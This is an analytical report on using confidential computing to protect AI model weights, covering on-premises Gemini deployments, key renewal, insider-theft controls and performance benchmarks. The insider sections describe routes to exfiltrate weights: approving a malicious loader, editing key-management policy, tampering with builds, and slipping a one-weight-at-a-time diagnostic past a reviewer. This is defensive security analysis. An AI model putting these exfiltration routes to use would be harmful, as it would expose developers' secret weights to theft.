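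Anthropic plans to build its own data centres. No cloud company would hold the machines that run its models there, but the copies it continues to offer through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be as exposed as before.

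## Can closed weights be served from a customer's or a foreign data centre?

Google already ships its closed Gemini models to run in other organisations' data centres. A TEE can stop the data centre's owner from copying the weights with an ordinary administrator's login, but it gives weaker protection against an owner who takes the server apart. No key system can recall a copy that someone has already made.

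### Who wants the models on site

Many organisations can't or won't send their data to an outside AI service. GitLab (2026), which sells tools for software developers, gives as examples a bank's trading algorithms, the software in a medical device and a defence contractor's control software. In April 2025, Google vice-president Shirodkar (2025) wrote in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that organisations with strict data rules had been limited to open-source models, which they often had to set up themselves.

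Governments are among the first buyers of on-premises Gemini. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI as early adopters. In India, the telecoms company Airtel sells defence and government organisations an "air-gapped" cloud, meaning one with no connection to outside networks. According to TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*, the cloud uses Google's technology, and Airtel's own staff run it on site.

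American policy also encourages developers to place models abroad. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Jang describes an executive order that promotes exports of complete AI packages, including chips, data centres, models and security measures. Jang expects American cloud companies to operate many of these data centres in partner countries, where local employees, building operators or the state could threaten the weights. The export programme requires security measures but doesn't specify what they should be at the hardware level.

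A customer that owns the building is harder to guard against than a cloud company. The customer hires the guards, controls the power and the network, and can keep the server for as long as it likes. It may also be able to buy identical servers and practise attacks on them. Stealing weights would put a cloud company's business with every other customer at risk, a deterrent that doesn't apply to a foreign intelligence service.

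A thief may need access to only one machine to steal the whole model. Google Cloud specifies a single Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs for the version of Gemini that runs on customers' own hardware, so that server holds the complete model.

### How a renewable key works

Pattern Labs and Anthropic name deployment on a customer's premises as one use of their reference design. To keep some control after the loader has received the data key, the developer can make the loader ask repeatedly for permission to continue:

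1. The developer records which server the customer will use and encrypts a copy of the weights with a data key made for that site.
2. The customer receives the encrypted weights, over a network or on a drive.
3. The loader starts in a TEE on the customer's server, passes attestation and receives the data key from the developer's key management service (KMS), this time with a signed expiry time.
4. Before that time, the loader sends a fresh attestation. The KMS renews the permission if the software is still approved and the customer still meets the developer's terms.
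5. If no renewal arrives, the loader erases the data key and the plaintext weights, and the model stops.

A "short-lived" data key can decrypt the same file indefinitely, so it expires only if the loader is programmed to delete it. The deletion code has to run inside the TEE, because a customer who controls the host could block a shutdown command sent from outside. The loader also needs a clock that the customer can't set back.

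Renewal is useful while the TEE is intact. If a customer stops paying or comes under sanctions, or a hostile group seizes the data centre, the developer can refuse to renew and the model will stop. The developer can also force customers to replace a loader that has a known flaw by refusing to renew permission for the old version.

Refusing renewal protects the weights much less once someone has broken the TEE. A thief with the plaintext weights can run them on other machines without the KMS. If he has only the data key, he can still decrypt the weights file already on the customer's disks. If he has extracted the chip's signing key, he may be able to forge attestations and keep receiving renewals.

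Renewal also doesn't reveal every attack in progress. A fresh attestation can show that the approved loader is running on a genuine chip, but it may not detect a probe attached to the server's memory. The customer could keep the model working normally while stealing the weights.

#### Google's thirty minutes

Google uses a form of renewal in the connected version of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software in customers' buildings. Google Cloud's documentation calls it a "heartbeat", a repeated exchange between the customer's server and Google. If it stops for more than 30 minutes, the confidential virtual machines that run the model shut down until the connection returns.

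This limits how long a customer can run the model after cutting the connection, but a customer who leaves the connection on can attack the hardware for longer than 30 minutes.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a looser arrangement, in which attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and the confidential virtual machine can then receive the keys to the model. Nvidia's point is that attestation doesn't slow down each request, but a developer who wants to be able to withdraw permission needs something closer to Google's system.

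That control makes the service less dependable for the customer. The model can stop if the data centre loses internet access for half an hour or if Google decides to stop it. A government that hosted the model in its own country to avoid depending on a foreign company would still need that company's permission every half hour.

### When the site has no network link

An air-gapped server cannot contact the developer's KMS, so the developer has to give up some control. The developer could put a KMS inside the customer's building, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the customer could use it to decrypt the weights if only software rules protected it. The KMS would therefore need its own protected hardware, which the customer would also have unlimited time to attack.

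The developer could instead grant permission for a long period, such as a year. It could not then withdraw permission early, and would have to send someone to the site to replace a flawed loader. Staff could also carry each attestation out on a drive and bring back a signed renewal. This restores some control, but daily renewals would mean daily trips, and some secure sites allow no drives in or out.

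The developer also loses a warning sign. If a connected server stops responding, someone can investigate, but the developer never receives signals from an air-gapped server, so it can't tell whether a ministry is using the server or someone has opened it up in a laboratory.

Cirrascale, an American cloud company, says it has solved much of this problem for Gemini. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, describes its server in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The server can run disconnected from Google and keeps the model only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone violates the confidential-computing protections, the server switches itself off, records the violation and then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

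According to Driggers, the customer can update the model by briefly connecting the server to Google over a private link, or Cirrascale can replace the whole server with one that has the new version. Replacing the server is hard to reconcile with keeping the model only in volatile memory, which is erased when the server has no power in transit. The replacement would presumably have to carry an encrypted copy of the model and some means of unlocking it on site, and a thief would look for that means of unlocking. Driggers doesn't explain this step, or how a permanently disconnected server recovers after a power cut.

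VentureBeat concludes that even physical possession of the server gives no access to the model. That goes further than the Confidential Computing Consortium, which treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. A server that shuts down when its firmware is altered may not detect a probe that only reads signals. Driggers does not say which kinds of tampering the server can detect, and the article cites no independent test that supports his account.

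### What vendors actually offer

Google has the clearest public example of a developer putting closed weights in a TEE in a customer's building. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says that confidential virtual machines and Intel's attestation service protect "model weights and prompt data in use". That claim goes further than Google's descriptions of Private AI Compute, which are about users' data.

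Google Cloud's documentation explains the heartbeat but does not mention a decryption key, so it is unclear whether the server must obtain a new key after a shutdown. It describes attestation through Intel's service but does not specify whether the heartbeat also checks the GPUs, which hold the plaintext weights most of the time.

The customer also has time alone with the server before Google's software is on it, and a normal reason to open the case later. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and installs the server before Google's technician arrives to set up the software, and remains responsible for maintenance.

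The air-gapped version, by contrast, runs on hardware supplied by Google, according to Sambi (2026) in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*. This should make tampering before delivery harder. But neither Sambi nor Shirodkar, both Google vice-presidents, explains how a disconnected server gets the key to the weights or what happens when someone tampers with the server.

On-site customers also had an older model, at least in the documented configuration. Google Cloud's documentation for the connected version listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash in June 2026, although in April Sambi had announced a preview of the "latest Gemini Flash models" on newer Nvidia GPUs. By July, Google was offering Gemini 3.5 Flash to Indian companies through its own cloud, as The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026) reports.

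On-premises deployment doesn't seem to be strictly limited to older or smaller models, though. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported in 2025 that Google would offer Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model than Flash, on customers' premises and in air-gapped environments. TechTarget called it the first proprietary frontier model available this way, and said that Anthropic and OpenAI did not then support such deployments of their latest models.

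Other companies offer parts of a system but have no frontier model to put in it. Red Hat is working with the open-source project Tinfoil on a design that packs the weights into an encrypted container image, the standard format for distributing cloud software. The customer can store and move the image with familiar tools. Both the model's developer and the user check the TEE's attestation first. Red Hat says the work is not part of a supported product and makes no promise to turn it into one.

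In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for attaching release conditions to weights. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the customer can run the infrastructure while the developer decides which serving software may use the model. The standard also covers keeping that permission current. But the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). So it can show that the rules work as written, but not that the hardware enforces them.

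| Offering | Model | Promise about the weights | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, connected | Gemini 2.5 Flash in the documentation; newer Flash models in preview | A TEE protects them in use | Needs a constant internet connection |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Gemini, including 2.5 Pro as planned in 2025 | Google's announcements give no specific method | No published account of how the key reaches the server |
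| Cirrascale's Gemini server | "Full blown Gemini", version not given | They stay in volatile memory, and tampering disables the machine | The evidence is the chief executive's description |
| Red Hat and Tinfoil | None | Only an attested TEE can decrypt them | Not a supported product |
| OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest | None | Only approved hardware can use them | Demonstration without real chips |

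Much of the marketing is about the customer's data. Cirrascale promises on its product page that data will never leave the customer's infrastructure and that the customer gives up no capability, but the page doesn't mention protecting Google's weights. According to Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026), Spectro Cloud uses Fortanix software to attest the CPU, GPU and firmware, and presents this as a way to keep sensitive data in the customer's environment. The same hardware can protect both the data and the weights, but a developer can't tell from a promise to the customer whether its weights are safe.

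### What OpenAI promises foreign governments

In OpenAI for Countries, the customer is a state. In its security statement for the programme, OpenAI promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models and says no person or organisation will get access without its direct approval. It also says it is working with the American agencies responsible for export controls.

This promise covers only whom OpenAI will authorise, so a government that controls the building might still be able to take the weights without authorisation. OpenAI does not say in the statement whether it will store weights in partner countries, who would own the servers, or where it would keep the keys. The risk of theft depends heavily on whether a partner gets a data centre that runs OpenAI's models or mainly gets access to models running elsewhere.

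OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold models. It writes that some advanced models may present risks under its Preparedness Framework that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments", and that it will assess the risk of each new deployment. It does not name the models or the environments, or say what level of risk would rule out a deployment, so outsiders cannot use the statement to check whether OpenAI should have refused a partner.

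### Which models should leave the developer's control?

The case for placing only less dangerous models on such sites starts from the fact that a theft is permanent. Every new site gives another owner a chance to steal the same model, and the developer loses if any one of them succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1 percent chance of a successful theft each year and that the sites are independent. With 50 sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

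1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

Nobody has good figures for the real chance of theft, and the sites would not be fully independent, because many would use the same chips. A newly discovered flaw in those chips could expose every site that uses them at once. The developer could fix the flaw at the sites it can reach, but that would not help if someone had already copied the model.

Besides the risk of theft, the developer can't see how people use a model at an air-gapped site, so it can't detect someone collecting answers to train an imitation or asking for help with a weapon. A safety classifier could run beside the model and block some requests, but it could not alert the developer. That may be reason enough not to run a model with dangerous abilities at such a site, even if the TEE were perfect.

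The main objection is that customers who can't get a closed model will use an open-weight one. Shirodkar says customers did this before Google's product existed, and GitLab says that organisations running their own models are months behind the frontier. OpenAI makes the argument in political terms, saying it wants to offer countries "democratic AI rails" as an alternative to AI from authoritarian states.

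These companies all sell something that benefits from the argument, and none of them gives figures for how many customers would switch. The argument also shows less about security than it seems to, because a bank that runs an open-weight model exposes no new weights to theft. Anyone could already download them. The developer loses a sale, and perhaps its government loses some influence. Those losses may be serious, but they have to be weighed against the added risk that a model that is still secret will be stolen, and they justify the risk only if they are greater.

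If GitLab's figure is right and open-weight models are only months behind, losing a closed model soon becomes less dangerous, because thieves could download something similar. A developer could wait until then to ship the model, but by then the customer has less reason to pay for it. The dispute is about the months in between, when the closed model is still clearly better and its theft would do the most harm.

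Some customers could avoid the choice by sending encrypted prompts to a TEE elsewhere, so that the weights don't have to go to the customer's building. GitLab offers this through Privatemode, a service that keeps source code encrypted even while the model processes it. This could suit a bank mainly worried that the AI provider will read its code, but not a military network with no outside connection or an organisation whose data isn't allowed to leave the country, even encrypted.

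For customers who need the model on site, who owns the data centre matters as much as which model is served. A domestic bank has little use for stolen weights and could lose a great deal in court if it took them. A foreign state may want the weights for its own military, and its courts are unlikely to help the developer. The same server with a 30-minute heartbeat could therefore be adequate for the bank but too risky for the state.

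## Can it keep a developer's own employees from copying weights?

Confidential computing can stop most employees from copying the weights of a deployed model. It gives less protection against the few people who approve the code in the TEE or control the decryption key, and it does not protect the copies that researchers use outside the TEE.

An employee starts out inside many of the defences that a customer or a cloud company would have to break through. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. One case RAND cites is that of a woman sentenced in 2012 to four years in prison for stealing trade secrets from Motorola. Hackers can also pose as employees by stealing their logins, so controls on staff help against outsiders too.

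### Who handles plaintext weights

Developers use plaintext weights in at least five kinds of work:

- **Training:** The accelerators adjust the weights over and over, and the training program regularly saves a checkpoint so that it can resume after a failure. Engineers restart failed runs from these files.
- **Fine-tuning:** A researcher loads a trained model, trains it further on a narrower set of examples and saves the new weights.
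- **Interpretability:** Researchers try to work out how a model reaches its answers by examining its weights and the intermediate values it computes.
- **Debugging:** If a model starts producing nonsense after a software change, an engineer may compare individual numbers before and after the change to find the fault.
- **Serving:** Engineers convert the weights to a format that suits the production chips, often with fewer bits per weight, and divide them among servers.

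All five tasks require a program to use the plaintext weights, but they seldom require a person to read them. An engineer restarting a training run has to choose a checkpoint but has no reason to open the file. Interpretability and debugging are harder cases because researchers want to look at particular numbers and often don't know in advance which ones.

### How many people should have access?

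RAND's limits at SL3 range from 20 to 100 people, depending on the kind of access, and those people should have to renew their permission periodically. Each authorised copy of the full weights also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer aggressively cuts the number of authorised people, for example to "the low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that stricter interfaces can ease this disagreement, because a researcher who can use the weights without reading them is less of a threat.

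RAND also wants developers to check the background of every employee, and to screen anyone with access to the weights every six months. Gekker and colleagues list staff vetting among their priorities too. But vetting misses people. RAND cites an American defence study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, but in the rest apparently nobody had. The true share of thieves nobody noticed may be higher, because the study couldn't include those who were never caught.

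### From reading weights to approving code

A TEE lets a developer remove most employees' read access to the weights without stopping their work. If the key management service (KMS) releases the decryption key only to the approved loader, an engineer can restart servers, replace disks and investigate network faults without being able to decrypt the weights.

A dishonest employee who wants the weights of a deployed model then needs one of a few powers:

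- **Approving code:** He can approve a loader that contains a hidden way to send the weights out.
- **Signing a release:** If he controls the build server or the signing key, he can add the hidden function after the reviewers have finished.
- **Changing the KMS policy:** He can give his own account permission to decrypt, or add a malicious loader to the approved list.
- **Running the approval system:** He can switch off the rule that requires a second person, or make an exception for himself.

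The developer can probably give these powers to far fewer people than need to work with the model. Theft also becomes easier to investigate. An employee who can read the weights may copy them while appearing to do normal work, but leaking them through the loader leaves behind a code change, a record of who approved it and a signed program. The employee could try to disguise the change as a mistake, but would still have to explain it.

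The developer has to protect all four powers equally well. If two people must approve every change to the loader but one administrator can edit the KMS policy alone, that administrator can bypass the loader and decrypt the weights. RAND similarly warns that requiring two approvals for code changes is useless if someone can force a change through or edit the files directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an outsider can also gain control of the KMS by recruiting or tricking an employee, or by taking over their computer.

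### Can a developer keep the weights from itself?

All this protects the weights only once they are in the TEE. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer may want to give up direct access to its own weights during or immediately after training, and they describe two ways to do it.

#### Destroying the plaintext after training

The developer can train the model on ordinary servers with strong security, encrypt the finished weights and immediately destroy the plaintext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "best-effort" method. It is the easier method to adopt because the training software doesn't have to change.

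Researchers can work normally during training, but one of them could also steal the weights in that period. Destroying the plaintext doesn't affect a copy that someone has already taken. The developer also has to find every checkpoint and backup, and it can't easily prove to anyone else that it has found them all.

Once the plaintext weights are gone, researchers can no longer open the model in an interpretability tool, fine-tune it with a new method or convert it for a new chip unless someone has written and approved a program that does the job inside a TEE. Developers can prepare such programs for routine work, so the restriction would most affect unplanned work, such as finding out why a model has begun to behave strangely months after its release. Some of that work is safety research, so protecting the weights this way could make it harder to discover that the model is dangerous.

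#### Training inside a TEE

Alternatively, the developer can train the model in a TEE from the start. The TEE generates the random initial weights, trains them, and encrypts every checkpoint before storing it outside. No employee ever has a plaintext copy, so the developer doesn't need to destroy any.

Using a TEE during training obstructs research. Engineers change training code frequently, and when a run goes wrong they want to look inside the model to see why. In a TEE, each new version of the code would need approval, and the engineers would see only the measurements that the approved program releases. If the measurement that would explain the fault weren't among them, they would have to change the program, get it approved and run it again.

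The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the design of confidential training, and training on large clusters also raises problems of cost and hardware support.

#### How much freedom can researchers keep?

Giving researchers a more flexible program would make both methods less disruptive, but it can also let them copy the weights. Researchers often write their own loss function, the formula that measures a model's errors during training. RAND warns that if a program accepts any loss function and returns the result, an engineer can easily use it to extract the weights. For example, the engineer might write a function that returns the value of one weight, then do the same for the next.

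A developer could instead let researchers work freely with small models but use the frontier model only through approved programs. In the research environment, RAND is mainly concerned with work on trained, large-scale models. A team could develop an interpretability method on a small model, then submit the finished program for approval. This would suit methods that work the same way at any size, but researchers often want to study the frontier model because it does things that smaller ones can't.

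Neither way of training keeps the weights from the developer as an organisation. The people who can approve a loader that protects the weights can also approve one that writes them to a disk. To rule that out, the developer would have to tie the key permanently to one program, and could then never fix a bug in that program or move the model to another. In practice, a developer can at most ensure that no employee acting alone can get the weights.

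### How much does a second approver help?

Suppose 20 employees can approve changes to the loader. Over some period, each has an independent 1 percent chance of being subverted through bribery, blackmail or a stolen login. The 1 percent is only an illustration.

If one approval is enough, the weights are at risk as soon as anyone is subverted. The chance of that is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

If every change needs two approvals, the attacker has to subvert at least two people. To find the chance of that, subtract the chance that exactly one of the 20 is subverted:

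1 − 0.99²⁰ − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 1.7 percent.

The second approval therefore cuts the risk to less than a tenth of what it was. Reducing the number of approvers from 20 to 10 also helps. The chance of at least one subverted approver falls by about half, to 9.6 percent, and the chance of at least two falls by about three quarters, to 0.4 percent. This supports RAND's advice to keep such groups small. But each approver would have to review twice as much code, and tired reviewers miss more problems.

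#### When the approvers fail together

The calculation is too optimistic, because the same event can subvert several approvers. They may report to one manager, who can pressure them all. One IT system may control all their laptops, so an intruder who takes over that system can approve changes in all their names. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee will probably look for a second.

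Suppose there is an additional 1 percent chance of an event that subverts at least three approvers at once:

| Approvals needed | Risk if approvers fail only independently | Risk with the shared event added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 19% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

An event that subverts all the approvers at once adds little to the risk when one approval is enough, but it accounts for almost all the risk when three are required. Requiring a fourth or fifth approver would help little if the same event could subvert them too. The developer would do better to choose approvers from different teams, with different managers and separately managed computers.

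Several of RAND's measures address copying by employees, including SL4's 24-hour wait for changes to the code that gives access to the weights. RAND also wants staff to know how to report suspicious access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, in case a senior official is involved. Even at SL4, no individual or pair may physically reach the machines without further approval.

#### How to deceive an honest reviewer

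A dishonest employee may not need an accomplice if he can trick the second approver. In the example with 20 independent approvers, the chance that exactly one is subverted is 16.5 percent. If he can get a malicious change past an honest colleague one time in ten, the total risk under a two-person rule rises from 1.7 to 3.3 percent. He may also get several attempts, because a reviewer who rejects a malicious change may take it for an ordinary mistake.

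The reviewer can read the source code carefully and still approve a malicious program if someone has compromised the build server. The KMS identifies the program by its measurement, a string of characters that means nothing to a person. Unless the reviewer can reproduce the build himself, he is trusting whoever told him which program a new measurement belongs to.

A reviewer can also misjudge the source code itself. He will probably recognise a function that sends out the whole weights file, but he might accept a diagnostic tool that returns one weight at a time. The person proposing the tool may have a good explanation for why engineers need it. The reviewer therefore has to consider what a function would reveal after a million uses, not only after one.

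A developer can test its reviewers instead of relying on their diligence. RAND's SL3 calls for an outside red team with employee credentials, so that it can act as a dishonest insider. Such a team could propose a loader that secretly leaks the weights and see whether any reviewer objects.

### What developers have published about insiders

In June 2024, OpenAI described an internal service called AccessManager, which sends employees' access requests to designated approvers. More than one person must approve access to research storage that holds model weights, and permission for sensitive resources expires unless the employee renews it. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions than an employee might have requested, and people checked the suggestions. Several people must approve a change to infrastructure code before OpenAI deploys it.

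In 2024, at least, these rules covered two of the important powers, access to the files and approval of code. But the approvals OpenAI describes are for granting access to the storage, not for each use of it. An employee with access could presumably read the weights on his own until his permission expired, subject to monitoring that OpenAI keeps secret. OpenAI also says it is sometimes vital to allow exceptions for research, with other controls to compensate, and a dishonest employee would have good reason to ask for one.

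The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for confidential computing. This would protect against insiders only to the extent that the company also controls who may approve the code.

#### Anthropic's changing treatment of insiders

Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights, but it has been cautious about claiming that its security would stop a well-placed employee. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) aimed the ASL-3 security standard at attackers who don't work for a state. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the standard at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but on 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders".

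The standard already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new wording also excluded less sophisticated ones, as well as employees with no connection to any state who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. This last group includes many of the people in the best position to steal the weights.

Anthropic called the revision minor. Critics objected that the company had lowered the requirement about a week before announcing that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. Whether the change was minor depends largely on how many employees could get such access, which the critics did not know. The exclusion let Anthropic meet its own standard without showing that its controls would stop those employees, though it didn't remove any of the controls.

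Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The most demanding recommendations apply once AI can replace a developer's entire research staff at competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A developer should then make a strong argument that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions or monitoring that cover everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff.

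This recommendation covers the people whom Anthropic excluded in 2025, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. For itself, it plans to log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. It describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as public targets, not hard commitments. Such monitoring could deter a thief or help to catch one, but it won't keep the weights from leaving unless it works fast enough to interrupt the copying.

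The 2026 recommendation also covers harm that doesn't involve theft. Anthropic points out that a developer's internal tools may be less restricted than its products, and that an insider might modify a model without permission. An employee who can ask an unrestricted internal model for help with a weapon doesn't need to copy its weights. A TEE would run that request like any other, so the developer also has to control what its employees may do with the model.

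## What does it cost, and which chips and workloads support it?

Measurements on Nvidia's GPUs show that confidential mode can reduce output by as little as 1 percent or by more than a third, depending largely on the software that serves the model. Frontier developers also use chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, whose support for confidential computing is weaker or less well documented. Training a frontier model in confidential mode is much harder than serving one.

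### How much slower is inference?

Benchmarks measure how much confidential mode slows a model by running it with the mode on and off and comparing throughput, the number of tokens or requests completed per second. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, tested an H100 in 2025 and found that the loss of throughput almost disappeared as models got larger. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that the larger of their two models lost slightly more throughput than the smaller one.

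Three groups have since tested Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper: Yin and Wang (*The Serialized Bridge*, 2026), Asad and Grunseid (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026), and Nvidia. In the table, "at once" means the number of requests in progress together, which largely sets the batch size.

| Test | Accelerators | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
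|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | 1 H100 | 3 billion weights | Average over batches of 1 to 128 | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | 1 H100 | 32 billion weights | Average over batches of 1 to 128 | 0.3% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 at once | 26% |
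| Nvidia | B300, number not given | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 32 at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once | 2.8–3.6% |

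Wang, Waqas and Smith report their losses as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the difference by the confidential-mode figure. The percentages in the table are relative to the normal-mode figure, as in the Blackwell tests.

A developer that loses 3 percent of its throughput needs about 3 percent more accelerators to serve the same number of users. One that loses 35 percent needs 54 percent more, which few companies would accept on a large fleet.

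The low figures are plausible for a well-tuned system, but Nvidia sells the chips and has an interest in low figures, and Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once. The largest model in the table has 397 billion weights, while the largest frontier models have trillions. None of the Blackwell tests measured a model spread over several servers.

### Where the time goes

Confidential computing hardly slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang timed a large matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. Nvidia's GPUs don't encrypt their own memory, so the chip doesn't have to decrypt a weight each time it reads one. (Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, which seems to be a mistake.) The delays occur when commands or data enter or leave the GPU.

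The CPU tells the GPU what to do by launching many small programs, called kernels. In confidential mode each launch crosses an encrypted channel, and Asad and Grunseid found that this adds about 12 microseconds. When a model generates text, it produces one token per user in each step, so

added time per step ≈ launches per step × 12 microseconds.

In a test of vLLM, a popular serving program, a step needed about 185 launches. With eight requests in the batch, it took 4.5 milliseconds normally and 6.8 in confidential mode. The developer can avoid most of this delay with a CUDA graph, which records many launches so that the CPU can submit them as one. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step cut the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent. Larger batches also help, because the delay stays the same while each step does more work. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports this pattern on Nvidia's H200.

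The GPU also has to send each new token back to the CPU. Normally it does this while computing the next step. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. This accounts for the 34 to 39 percent loss in the table, and larger batches don't reduce it. The main patch that Asad and Grunseid tested moves the wait to a separate thread so the rest of the program can continue.

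Yin and Wang found that one of vLLM's default optimisations, which tries to overlap copying with computing, can become harmful. Turning it off on a B300 recovered 57 percent of the lost throughput, because the copies could not overlap with computing and the attempt added time.

Tinfoil (2026) expects a standard called TDISP to reduce the overhead of copying once software such as the Linux kernel supports it. TDISP lets the GPU exchange encrypted data with the CPU's TEE directly instead of through shared memory.

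#### Links between GPUs

In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encrypting the NVLink connections between GPUs that share a model reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11 to 18 percent. Very small messages took four times as long. The effect on users depends on how often the GPUs exchange data.

The GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, so the performance loss is largest for short answers. With eight GPUs and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss fell from 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048. Each figure comes from a single run, and results can vary by about two percentage points between runs. Splitting the model over four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss and kept 94 percent of the throughput, but this only works if the model fits on four GPUs.

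#### Start-up

Attestation adds little delay if it happens only once. Biderman and colleagues measured a delay of 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat, when the user's device checked the server. A key management service (KMS) that protects weights needs to check a loader only when the loader starts.

Loading the weights can take longer in confidential mode, because a single connection from the CPU to a B300 carries about 11 gigabytes a second instead of 55. In that mode, Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with vLLM's default method, and 8.4 seconds with a method that used several connections in parallel. The difference between these times reflects the loading software more than the slowdown from confidential mode.

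Slow loading matters most to a service that changes models often. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models were repeatedly swapped in and out of an H100, throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential mode. This means confidential mode reduced throughput by 31 to 41 percent. A developer that keeps one popular model on each machine would mostly avoid this slowdown.

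### Which accelerators support it?

Nvidia has the best-documented support. The entries for AMD and Amazon rely on Jang's survey of public documentation from April 2026.

| Accelerator | Isolation | Attestation | Encrypted links | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Built into the GPU | Signed by the GPU | CPU to GPU | On sale with the feature since July 2023 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Built in, for groups of up to eight GPUs | Signed with a key fused into the chip | CPU to GPU, and GPU to GPU | Nvidia's description, 2026 |
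| Nvidia Rubin | "Third generation" of Nvidia's confidential computing | Presumably as on Blackwell | Across a whole rack, according to VentureBeat | Undated product page |
| AMD Instinct | Extends the CPU's TEE to the GPU; no TEE on the GPU itself | The CPU's TEE authenticates the GPU | CPU to GPU | April 2026 |
| Google TPU | A hardened platform "comparable to a typical TEE" | By Google's internal service | Between servers; Google does not mention links between chips | November 2025 |
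| AWS Trainium | Through Amazon's Nitro System | AWS can verify the software before the weights are decrypted | No encryption described | April 2026 |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | June 2026 |

On Hopper, customers protect several GPUs together with a mode that Nvidia calls Protected PCIe. Yin and Wang explain that it gives one customer the whole group of GPUs and treats the links between them as private. Jang also says that encryption between GPUs began with Blackwell, so Jain and colleagues seem to overstate Hopper's protection when they say it encrypts this traffic.

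Blackwell still leaves a gap in attestation. Yin and Wang found that a customer can verify the GPUs but not the host software that routes NVLink traffic between them. Encryption should limit what the host could learn by misrouting that traffic.

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents Rubin as a way for frontier developers to expand across other companies' infrastructure. VentureBeat reports that a Rubin GPU has two and a half times the inference computing power of a Blackwell GPU. That could increase the percentage of performance lost to confidential computing, because a faster GPU spends relatively more of its time waiting for the CPU. Yin and Wang saw this effect when the same software lost about 10 percent on a slower Blackwell card and 26 percent on a B300.

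#### Do TPUs support it now?

Jang reports that a Google representative said in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, but that Google might add it to the roadmap if demand grew. A month later, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) described security hardware on TPUs starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. The two accounts are compatible because Google built the protected platform for its own service, and its own systems check the attestations. It did not say that outside developers could rent TPUs with the same protection.

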